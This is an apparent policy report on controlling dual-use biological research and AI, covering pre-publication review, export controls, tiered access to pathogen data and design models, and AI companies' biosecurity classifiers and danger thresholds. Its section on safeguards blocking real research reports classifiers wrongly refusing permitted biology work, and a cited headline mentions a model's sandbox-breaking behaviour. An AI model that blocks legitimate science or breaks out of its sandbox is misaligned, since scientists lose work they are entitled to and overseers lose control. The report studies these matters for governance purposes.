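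Funders may not understand a project well enough to see its dangers. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, said at the workshop that researchers can analyse the risks of their own systems better than funders can. Imperiale agreed that researchers know their work best, but said they tend to be optimistic about its value and unaware of the risks.

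It therefore makes sense for the researchers to explain what a result makes possible, and for people with security expertise and no stake in the project to judge how someone might misuse it. A journal's review is then a last check for hazards they missed.

### Papers written by AI and papers without an editor

AI systems can now produce a manuscript with little human help. King describes a system called The AI Scientist that automated a computational project from the first idea through code and analysis to a finished paper, followed by a simulated peer review. He distinguishes assistants, which a scientist directs closely, from agentic systems, which plan and carry out many steps of computational research.

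A dangerous result is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, so reviewers can apply the same test whether or not AI was used. But AI use can affect how well the human author knows the work. RAND's forms and the American rules both rely on a lead scientist who can say early on what a project might find. A scientist who used an AI assistant to improve the prose can still do this, but one who gave an agentic system a broad goal may first see the result in the finished manuscript.

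The assessment at the end of a project therefore matters more for this kind of work. Someone with the right expertise should read the manuscript before it goes anywhere, including to a preprint server. A simulated peer review is a poor substitute, especially if it checks only scientific quality. A model that missed a danger when writing a paper could easily miss it again when reviewing it.

AI could also increase the number of papers and the number of groups able to produce them. A small committee could manage *Nature*'s six papers over two years, but not hundreds. If 50 groups instead of ten could reach the same dangerous result, and each had a 5% chance of misjudging it, the chance of at least one wrongful release would rise from 40% to 92%.

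That calculation again assumes independent mistakes. If all 50 groups asked the same AI model whether their result was safe, they would mostly be right or wrong together. This would make a release less likely overall, but a vote among the groups would offer almost no protection.

#### Blogs and company websites

Work posted on a blog may have no outside reviewer. Gitter pointed out that many developers of biological AI tools skip journals. Other workshop participants noted that industry researchers have little incentive to publish in traditional journals, and several thought these researchers needed more specific guidelines.

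In these cases an employer's review is the most promising check, because it can happen before any release, whatever the outlet. RAND's framework works this way. Jim Brase said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research but lacked the tools and policies to decide on releases consistently.

An independent scientist with a worrying draft has fewer options. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told the National Academies that someone who emailed the agency about a manuscript might set off a review by internal committees and even the NSABB. She said such cases would be extremely rare and doubted that they justified a formal process. She spoke in 2016 or 2017, when far fewer people could produce such a manuscript on a computer. The 2026 policy's paragraph on publication mainly concerns funded research on its way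 to a journal, so it does not give independent scientists a formal process either.

### What the US government can forbid

The US government has little power to stop a private citizen from publishing unclassified biology. The First Amendment protects free speech, and American courts are particularly reluctant to ban a publication in advance. In 1979, however, a federal judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never decided whether the ban was lawful.

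In 2017 the lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin told the National Academies that extending export controls to privately produced research could lead to First Amendment challenges. But they noted that the government had so far won the challenges to its arms-export rules, sometimes narrowly, because the courts gave priority to national security. It is hard to predict how a court would treat an AI-generated biological design.

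The main alternative to open publication of government-funded research is classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that this was impractical for the H5N1 papers because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting.

#### The exemption for published information

Export controls are a limited alternative because, although they cover technical information as well as goods, they generally exempt published information. The main set, the Export Administration Regulations, applies to dozens of microbes and to related technology. But eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the text in force in August 2026, generally excludes unclassified technology and software that has been "published". BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, extends this exclusion to manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that a scientist sends to co-authors, editors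 or reviewers intending to make them public. The exceptions cover certain encryption software and technology for making firearms, not biology. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* separately exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

The exemption therefore depends on whether the scientist intends to publish, regardless of how dangerous the information is. The National Academies noted that scientists who voluntarily accept limits on sharing their results can make those results subject to export controls. Someone who posts a hazardous design publicly may thus face fewer export rules than someone who sends it privately to trusted colleagues abroad.

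A second set of controls, for weapons, is stricter about information posted online. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that posting information online without government approval does not by itself exempt it from these rules. But since the end of that year, the weapons controls have covered only the most sensitive pathogens that someone has effectively turned into weapons. Neither set of controls stops American citizens from exchanging information with each other inside the United States.

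Strosnider and Hindin warned that stricter export rules could also lead scientists to avoid voluntary security reviews and publish quickly to qualify for the exemption for published work.

The government has more control if it acts before the research begins, when it can classify a project or attach conditions to a grant. If a private team has made no such agreement, officials can still ask it not to publish, as they did unsuccessfully with the milk paper.

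## How can a result be shared without publishing all of it?

Scientists can publish a study's findings and share the hazardous details only with people who have been vetted. *Science* accepted this arrangement for a Microsoft-led study in October 2025. Researchers have since proposed similar controls for data on dangerous viruses and for biological AI models, but few are in use, and there is little public evidence of how well they work.

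### Between full release and refusal

A result usually has several parts, and researchers can decide separately whether to share each one. For a biological model, the main parts are the code, the training data and the weights (the trained parameters). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains what others can do with different combinations of these. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge the developers' methods. A skilled user who also has the data, and can afford the computing, can rebuild the model. Anyone with the code and the weights can run the finished model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

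Authors can also decide who gets the material, when, and whether they receive a copy.

| Arrangement | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything, permanently | The first SARS-CoV-2 genome |
| Staged release | The material later, when a repair is ready or the danger has passed | The Microsoft-led study |
| Registration | A copy, after giving a name and accepting terms | The GISAID virus database |
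| Online use | Answers from a model that stays on the developer's computers | The public version of AlphaFold 3 |
| Vetted access | A copy, after a review and a signed agreement | The withheld data from the Microsoft-led study |
| Supervised use | Results that the holder's staff produce or oversee | An epidemic model at a US national laboratory |
| Refusal | At most a general warning | Toxic chemicals designed by AI |

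The national laboratory's model predicts in detail how an epidemic would spread through the United States. Carter and Butchello report that government agencies can request a scenario, but the laboratory's staff run the model and explain the results in briefings. This gives the laboratory a lot of control, but few journals will publish findings from a model that its authors can't share.

In the last example, researchers used AI to generate chemicals that it predicted would be as toxic as nerve agents. They published a warning but withheld the chemical structures, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

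### A repair before disclosure

In their study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and helped the suppliers repair most of it. They had to decide when to reveal the weakness and how much to reveal.

They began in late 2023, while preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, attended the workshop and told them they probably should not distribute their paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Officials stepped in on the H5N1 papers only after the researchers had submitted their manuscripts.

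The team followed a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and keeps it secret until they have. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the partners worked confidentially for ten months on ways to find and repair the weakness. They published on 2 October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the repair.

This case was easier than H5N1 because the people who most needed the details were a small number of suppliers who could fix the problem by updating their software. But WBHM reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the designs, which gave the authors a reason to withhold some details even after the update.

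### The first rejection and the journal's agreement

Before submitting the paper, Horvitz's team spent weeks talking with government agencies and biosecurity experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while some wanted to reveal less.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, since the authors were trying to stop malicious people from reproducing it. Readers of a paper with the methods removed have to trust the authors, and a claim that a worldwide safeguard has failed requires a lot of trust.

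The researchers solved this by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from research. Approved scientists could then get what they needed to check the study, and *Science* accepted this in place of full publication. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

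The arrangement resolves the questions that Philip Campbell of *Nature* had raised about selective sharing. IBBIS holds the data and chooses the recipients, and no university has to keep the file confidential. Because the authors arranged this before publication, the editors avoided the choice they nearly faced in 2012 between a full paper and one that nobody could check.

### How the IBBIS scheme works

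A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives the data or code.

One paper sorted its material into several tiers by hazard, with low-risk summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data in the middle ones, and the most critical software in the highest. Someone checking a figure may therefore not need the tools that produced the paper's designs.

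The scheme also has long-term provisions. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely, modelled on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. Without these provisions, a restriction could outlast the danger, or the data could disappear when a grant ended.

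IBBIS is not fully independent of the study. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's web page about the work, lists Tessa Alexanian as an author, and Carter and Butchello give her affiliation as IBBIS. Her involvement means IBBIS understands the material, but a critic who wanted the data to challenge the paper would have to apply to an organisation that helped produce it. Having an outside reviewer assess such requests would remove this conflict of interest.

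By early December 2026, 14 months after publication, there appeared to be no public count of how many researchers had applied or how many IBBIS had approved. Horvitz writes that the scheme allows others to replicate and extend the work, but outsiders cannot tell how often anyone has, which limits what they can learn from the scheme. IBBIS could publish the number of requests, approvals and refusals, the typical waiting time and the applicants' countries without revealing anything hazardous.

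It is also unclear how dangerous the withheld material is, because nobody made the redesigned proteins to see how many would work. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them. Approved researchers can verify the computer analysis, but they probably cannot confirm the hazard that justifies withholding the material.

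### Biosecurity Data Levels

The IBBIS scheme protects the material from one study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes a general system that sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter restrictions at each higher level.

The level depends on how much the data would be expected to help an AI model gain a dangerous ability, such as designing a more transmissible virus. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels in detail in their longer paper on securing pathogen data. In simplified form, they are:

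| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None, though monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the planned use |
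| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus, for viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The great majority of biological data would stay unrestricted at Level 0. The higher levels mostly contain measurements that link a virus's genes to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues rank these measurements above plain sequences because cells and bodies are so complicated that it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread or how sick it will make people.

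The names of the data levels resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate. Data from a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory could belong at any data level.

The definitions are still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They accept that the levels need more work, and want an expert board to turn them into objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities.

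#### Why only new data?

The restrictions would apply only to data that scientists have not yet created. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that removing public data from the internet would probably fail because people already have copies, and that it could harm research and public health. She adds that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need.

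A US programme restricts who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but many of their genetic sequences are public in GenBank, a government database. Judd (2026) points out this gap in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* and includes these sequences among the data that should have controlled access. Controlled access makes sense for unpublished sequences, but a new rule for those already in GenBank would mainly inconvenience people who follow it.

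Restricting only new data would probably add little protection at Level 1, because public databases already hold millions of viral sequences. Controls have a better chance of making a difference at Levels 3 and 4, where data are much scarcer.

#### Sharing data in an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Experience with SARS-CoV-2 supports this exemption, because the virus's genome helped laboratories start work on tests and vaccines within days.

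*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, argues that the exemption would be hardest to use when it was most needed. When the genome appeared on 10 January 2020, nobody knew that the virus would cause a pandemic. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how it attached to human cells, which could have put their data at Level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before the scale of the threat was clear, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had met.

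This is a serious problem, but better rules could solve much of it. A government could make the exemption automatic when health officials report an unexplained cluster of cases, and let the panel restore restrictions later if the cluster turned out not to be an outbreak. However, some sensitive data would become public during false alarms, and nobody could make it secret again.

#### Bringing the code to the data

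At Levels 3 and 4, scientists would use a secure (or "trusted") research environment, a protected computer system where approved users can analyse data without downloading them.

Suppose a vaccine team wants to train a model on Level 3 data. The team first identifies its members, describes the project and signs an agreement. It then sends its code to run on the data inside the system, which has no incoming internet connection. A reviewer checks the output before any of it leaves. The team can take away a table of results, but not the underlying records.

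Medical researchers already share data without publishing all of it. The US government's All of Us programme, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people, has two main tiers of access. Anyone who accepts the terms online can see summary data. To use data on individuals, researchers need an approved institution, ethics training and a signed agreement, and they must analyse the data inside the programme's system. OpenSAFELY also gives researchers this kind of access to English health records.

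AI can make sharing harder because the result may be a trained model, and models can memorise parts of their training data. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of that data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore keep the weights of a model trained on very hazardous data inside the system. The vaccine team might have to keep using its model there, which would make the model harder to share with a partner or a manufacturer.

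The medical systems show that this method can support useful research, but they have not had to handle very large AI training runs. A secure environment for such runs would need much more computing power, and its reviewers would need to recognise dangerous biological designs as well as breaches of privacy.

#### Who would decide, and has anyone adopted the levels?

Under the proposal, a scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a trained committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to another independent body. The rules would also apply to private companies, unlike current American policy on dangerous research, which mostly covers federally funded work.

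No funder, repository or government appeared to have adopted the levels by early December 2026. In March, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) were still discussing them as a proposal on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. In May, Judd wrote that Congress had not acted on the planned Web of Biological Data either, and suggested that the Department of Energy start with a pilot project.

The closest official effort is NIH's draft policy on controlled-access data, which concerns people's privacy. The protected categories in CITI Program's summary include health records and face scans but not data on pathogens. The draft was open for comment from December 2025 to March 2026, and NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains the responses.

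After a 2025 conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general statement calling for controls on data and other measures to prevent the misuse of AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstates this support by reporting that they had endorsed the framework, which is more specific. Their endorsement shows that many scientists accept the principle, but not that they agree on five levels or on what belongs in each.

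### Managed access to design tools

Controls on data affect which models people can build, and managed access determines who can use those models once they exist. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a 2024 NTI report by Carter and Wheeler, recommended a shared platform where legitimate users could find and run biological models. Carter and Butchello's 2026 framework, also for NTI, is more detailed and draws on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop.

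The framework has four risk levels, and the checks depend on whether users download the model or use it online:

| Risk level | Example | Who can download it | Who can use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | A general model of DNA or proteins, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
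| 3. Medium | A model that helps a gene-therapy virus avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

At Level 2, the developer could check an applicant's email address and institutional affiliation. An applicant who has to give a reason for access might also join a video call and show that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

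Online use needs lighter checks because the developer keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual patterns of use.

Some developers already use parts of this approach. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Biohub, a research organisation, has a *Request for Research Access* form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform. A review may take up to 30 days, which is tolerable for an ordinary project but much too long in an outbreak.

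These examples are exceptions. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that biological models have almost no safeguards equivalent to those of the large AI companies, some of which offer biologists separate, vetted access. The framework also can't help with models that people have already downloaded, which probably include most of the tools that RAND Europe rated as high concern.

The risk levels are still rough. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point, and most of the developers they studied had judged risks case by case with little outside help. Yassif says NTI will next define the levels more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Until then, two developers could reasonably assign the same model different levels.

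### What if something leaks?

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a copy. Suppose each approved scientist has an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing control of the material through theft, carelessness or malice. With 20 scientists, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 200, it is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). A signed agreement may make people more careful, but nobody can undo a leak once it happens.

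A secure research environment reduces this risk because users never receive a copy of the data, but it puts a lot of hazardous data in one place. Judd warns that combining government datasets without tiered controls would create a single target for attackers. He prefers that each agency keep its own data, which researchers would search through a shared website.

Technical measures can help detect a leak or trace its source. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden marks in the data, alerts for unusual downloads, and decoy records that no honest user should need. But they acknowledge that the marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that false alarms could block legitimate work.

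Restricting access to a result can still be useful even if the result later leaks. If the alternative was to publish everything at the start, a leak leads to the same outcome later, though perhaps with more publicity. The DNA suppliers used the period of secrecy to fix their software. Restricting access is most valuable when defenders can use the delay in a similar way.

### Who gets left out?

Vetting tends to favour scientists at rich, established institutions, because reviewers can easily confirm their credentials. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision.

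Online access can partly offset this problem. Downloading a model is of little use to someone without the computers or expertise to run it. If a platform provides both, more people may be able to use a restricted model than an open one. This depends on the platform being free or cheap, and on users trusting its owner. Some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said some researchers fear that revealing their interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

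Slow or arbitrary decisions can also exclude people, so Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines and appeals. They report that NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained that some refusals seemed intended to block unpopular research. Horvitz's account of the IBBIS scheme doesn't mention deadlines or appeals.

James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse biology "may be very close to zero". If he is right, almost everyone that vetting delays or rejects is harmless. However, his count includes only people the company noticed, and one successful attacker could do enormous damage. The figure is a good argument for restricting very little, but it doesn't justify removing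 all restrictions.

### Who pays?

Unlike Microsoft, most university laboratories cannot afford an endowment. Someone has to pay for computers, lawyers and staff to check users, often for years after the original grant ends. One of Carter and Butchello's case studies describes an unnamed organisation that closely matches IBBIS. It expected to spend time verifying each user, and possibly to need legal advice on its agreements and on export controls. Staff at US national laboratories worried less about cost because they already had the computers and lawyers.

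Academic scientists also have little to gain from managing access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, says that promotion committees took years to start rewarding open software and mostly would not see a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A scientist who restricts a model may therefore do more work and get less credit.

Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would give developers a financial reason to take on that expense. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a secure research environment and that users' fees help to run it. Fees would help sustain the environment, but high fees would exclude the poorly funded laboratories that vetting already puts at a disadvantage.

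### Can a model learn the same thing from open data?

The Biosecurity Data Levels are based on the assumption that a model needs particular data to gain a particular ability. Some evidence supports this. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left out viral data. Some of the researchers behind the levels then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants would escape immunity.

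That experiment also supports controlling data, not just models. A developer can leave viral data out of an open model, but someone else can add them later if they are public. If the data are hard to get, developers have less reason to worry about releasing the model. Restricting a small amount of data could therefore allow more openness elsewhere.

But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will survive and multiply from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If larger models can predict dangerous traits from public sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve much less. Yassif also calls it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether controls would have to cover other biological data. Each extension of the controls would burden more scientists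 and weaken the claim that most data stay open.

Researchers could test whether a type of restricted data affects a model's abilities by training otherwise identical models with and without it, then comparing them on harmless proxy tasks. If the data made little difference, the board could move it to a lower level of restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues call for this kind of study, but a new model could make the results out of date.

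Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists who developed the levels, told Axios that people "don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends" and should try to prevent the worst outcomes even when the timing is uncertain. Her argument is strongest for the small amount of data at Level 4, because the data could become public while people waited for proof. It is much weaker for ordinary viral sequences, because many more scientists need them and anyone can already download millions of them.

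## What do AI companies withhold, and what do they publish about the danger?

AI companies withhold some answers about dangerous biology from most of their users. They also withhold much of the evidence behind their claims that this restriction is enough. They publish their conclusions, some test scores and a general description of their safeguards, so outsiders can usually see what a company decided but often can't check whether it was right.

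A body such as IBBIS can take its time over each application for restricted data, but a chatbot company has to decide almost instantly whether to answer each question, often knowing little about the person asking.

### How a company controls an answer

AI companies can limit what a model learns about dangerous biology by filtering its training text. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, gave companies lists of dangerous biological topics for this purpose. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that this work was used directly in several leading models.

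The company then trains the model on examples of requests to refuse, rewarding it for refusing them and for answering ordinary questions. But the model has to be both helpful and cautious, and it can misjudge a request. Companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate AI models that only judge whether a piece of text is dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its safety policy, including an October 2024 plan for combining these controls. It works in four stages:

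1. The company decides which safeguards apply to a user. Most people get the standard ones, while a vetted organisation may get looser ones.
2. One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer. The second updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer halfway through.
3. Slower checks follow after the conversation. A cheap model scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.
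4. If someone finds a way past the safeguards, staff retrain and retest the classifiers. In difficult cases a person decides what to do.

The plan was not binding, but much of it remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July version commits the company to classifiers at least as strong as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

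A company can learn more from an account's history than from a single message. One question about a virus may look like homework, but a month of questions from the same account may show that the user is working on a project. The company can then close the account or ask who is using it.

#### The same model with two sets of rules

Anthropic uses vetted access for one of its newest models. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers those instead.

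A biologist's organisation can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to the stronger model. Under the 2024 plan, Anthropic would judge applicants on how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their intended use is. OpenAI announced a similar special-access programme for life scientists in 2025.

#### Eleven months without the classifiers

A classifier only helps where the company has turned it on. Anthropic first released models with these biological safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where people rate and correct the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

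Most of those exchanges probably had nothing to do with dangerous biology, and the models had still been trained to refuse dangerous requests. But the gap lasted almost a year at a company that had published detailed accounts of its safeguards. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

### The danger thresholds

The large companies decide how strictly to guard a model by comparing it with thresholds they have written themselves. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. In simplified form, the thresholds of the three companies are:

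| Company | Known weapons, or help for less capable people | New weapons, or help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: can stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: gives meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without people |
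| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 is the most detailed. To meet it, a model must be able to take the place of a specialist whom a weapons team lacks, from the weapon's design through to its use. That specialist would be one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and the team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top universities. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

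The policy compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, each improvement could look small even when the total change was large.

#### Where the newest models stand

AI companies publish a report with a model, called a model card or system card. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and gives it the same biological protections as Opus 5.

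Treating a threshold as reached is a precaution and does not mean anyone has shown a beginner making a weapon with the model's help. The only randomised laboratory trial used 2025 models and found no significant effect on novices. Companies can reasonably act before they have proof, because trials take a year to arrange.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this much less clear than its judgments on earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true, because a model could help attackers by speeding up their team's work, while CB-2 requires it to replace a rare specialist.

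Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May, shortly before it published that judgment. The company says the change makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern", and it published a marked-up copy showing the changes. The revision may well be an improvement, but Anthropic writes the threshold, tests the model and decides the result, so a change just before a close decision is a good reason to get an outside opinion.

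As a precaution, OpenAI has treated some models as High capability in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for biology, although an earlier model had triggered a warning set below that threshold. Both companies have since released much more capable models, so these decisions mainly show how the thresholds work. They cannot be used to rank the companies' models, because the companies use different criteria. For example, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google considers expected harm.

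#### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also warned that safeguards can fail and that people have already bypassed some, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the filing.

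That sounds more worrying than the company's reply to the *New York Times* in April, which stressed that plausible text is far from what an attacker needs. Part of the difference is due to the audience. Companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly because investors can sue over an omission, while a press office has an incentive to play risks down. The filing is still consistent with the model cards, in which the company has treated CB-1 as reached for some time.

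### When the safeguards block real research

The best public evidence on wrongful refusals comes from Anthropic's corrections. In August 2026 it cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1.

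Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. If so, and if people asked similar questions in both periods, at least 40% of the biology blocks in 5.1 added no protection. Outsiders can't check the claim of equal strength without access to Anthropic's tests, and the number of blocks doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

Some wrongful blocks are unavoidable because real attackers are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot ten million biology questions and 100 of them come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. More than 99.9% of the questions it blocks will be harmless, even though it is very accurate.

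This burdens each of them less than a flat refusal would, since Opus 5 may still give a good answer. But the burden falls mostly on scientists who study viruses and toxins, many of whom work on vaccines or treatments. They can apply for vetted access, but as with restricted data, this may be harder for a small laboratory than for a large company.

#### Scientists with an unclear purpose

Vetting also has to deal with real scientists whose aims are uncertain. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. One concern was gain-of-function research at a military institution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that nobody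 knew whether the research was meant for a weapon.

These users would probably have passed a simple check that they were qualified, employed biologists. A company therefore also has to judge an institution's intentions, which is difficult even for governments with intelligence agencies. It may refuse honest scientists because of where they work, or approve someone whose government plans to misuse their work.

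Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness in the Obama administration, read the report before publication. She said it gave real-world support to the concern that people were covertly trying to misuse advanced AI. The report is stronger evidence that people have tried this than that they have succeeded. Anthropic said that the older models it evaluated last year could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, and that it tightened its safeguards because its current models are more capable.

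### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

If a company says its model is safe, outsiders need to know what the company tested and how. But an attacker could learn from a full account which parts of a weapons project the model does well, or which safeguard is weakest. Bostrom described the same problem in defensive work generally.

#### Secret exam questions

Test-makers keep questions secret because a question about a dangerous procedure may itself be hazardous. A published question can also end up in a model's training data, so that the model later reproduces the answer and gets an inflated score. SecureBio has published a paper on its Virology Capabilities Test but kept several newer tests private, including one on human pathogens and another on molecular biology.

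Epoch AI, a research group, examined older model cards and found that question sets with automatic marking made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results of these tests, because test-makers usually publish some example questions. The companies had not said enough about their other evaluations for readers to know what the results meant.

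A trusted organisation can solve part of this by writing the questions, keeping them private and giving the same test to every company. SecureBio now licenses its evaluations to several companies. Outsiders can then compare scores and judge the test's difficulty from expert results and a few harmless sample questions. They still have to trust SecureBio that the hidden questions are relevant. Mueller and Donoughe themselves call it an open question how test scores translate into real-world risk.

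#### Redacted risk reports

Anthropic also publishes long reports that argue for a conclusion about risk. The public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out commercial secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. Only the second is an information hazard. A reader who finds a gap in the argument may not know whether the missing passage was withheld for security or for commercial reasons.

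Anthropic promises in its current policy to publish regular risk reports on its models, redacted to protect details such as training methods and the organisations it works with. Its February 2026 report has separate chapters on known and novel weapons. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), opens with a list of changes to the company's rules, including those on redaction and the threshold for novel weapons.

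The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The disclosure about the contractor platforms supports his view. However, a report that includes embarrassing facts may still omit worse ones, and he says his moderately positive view depends on the company not having done so.

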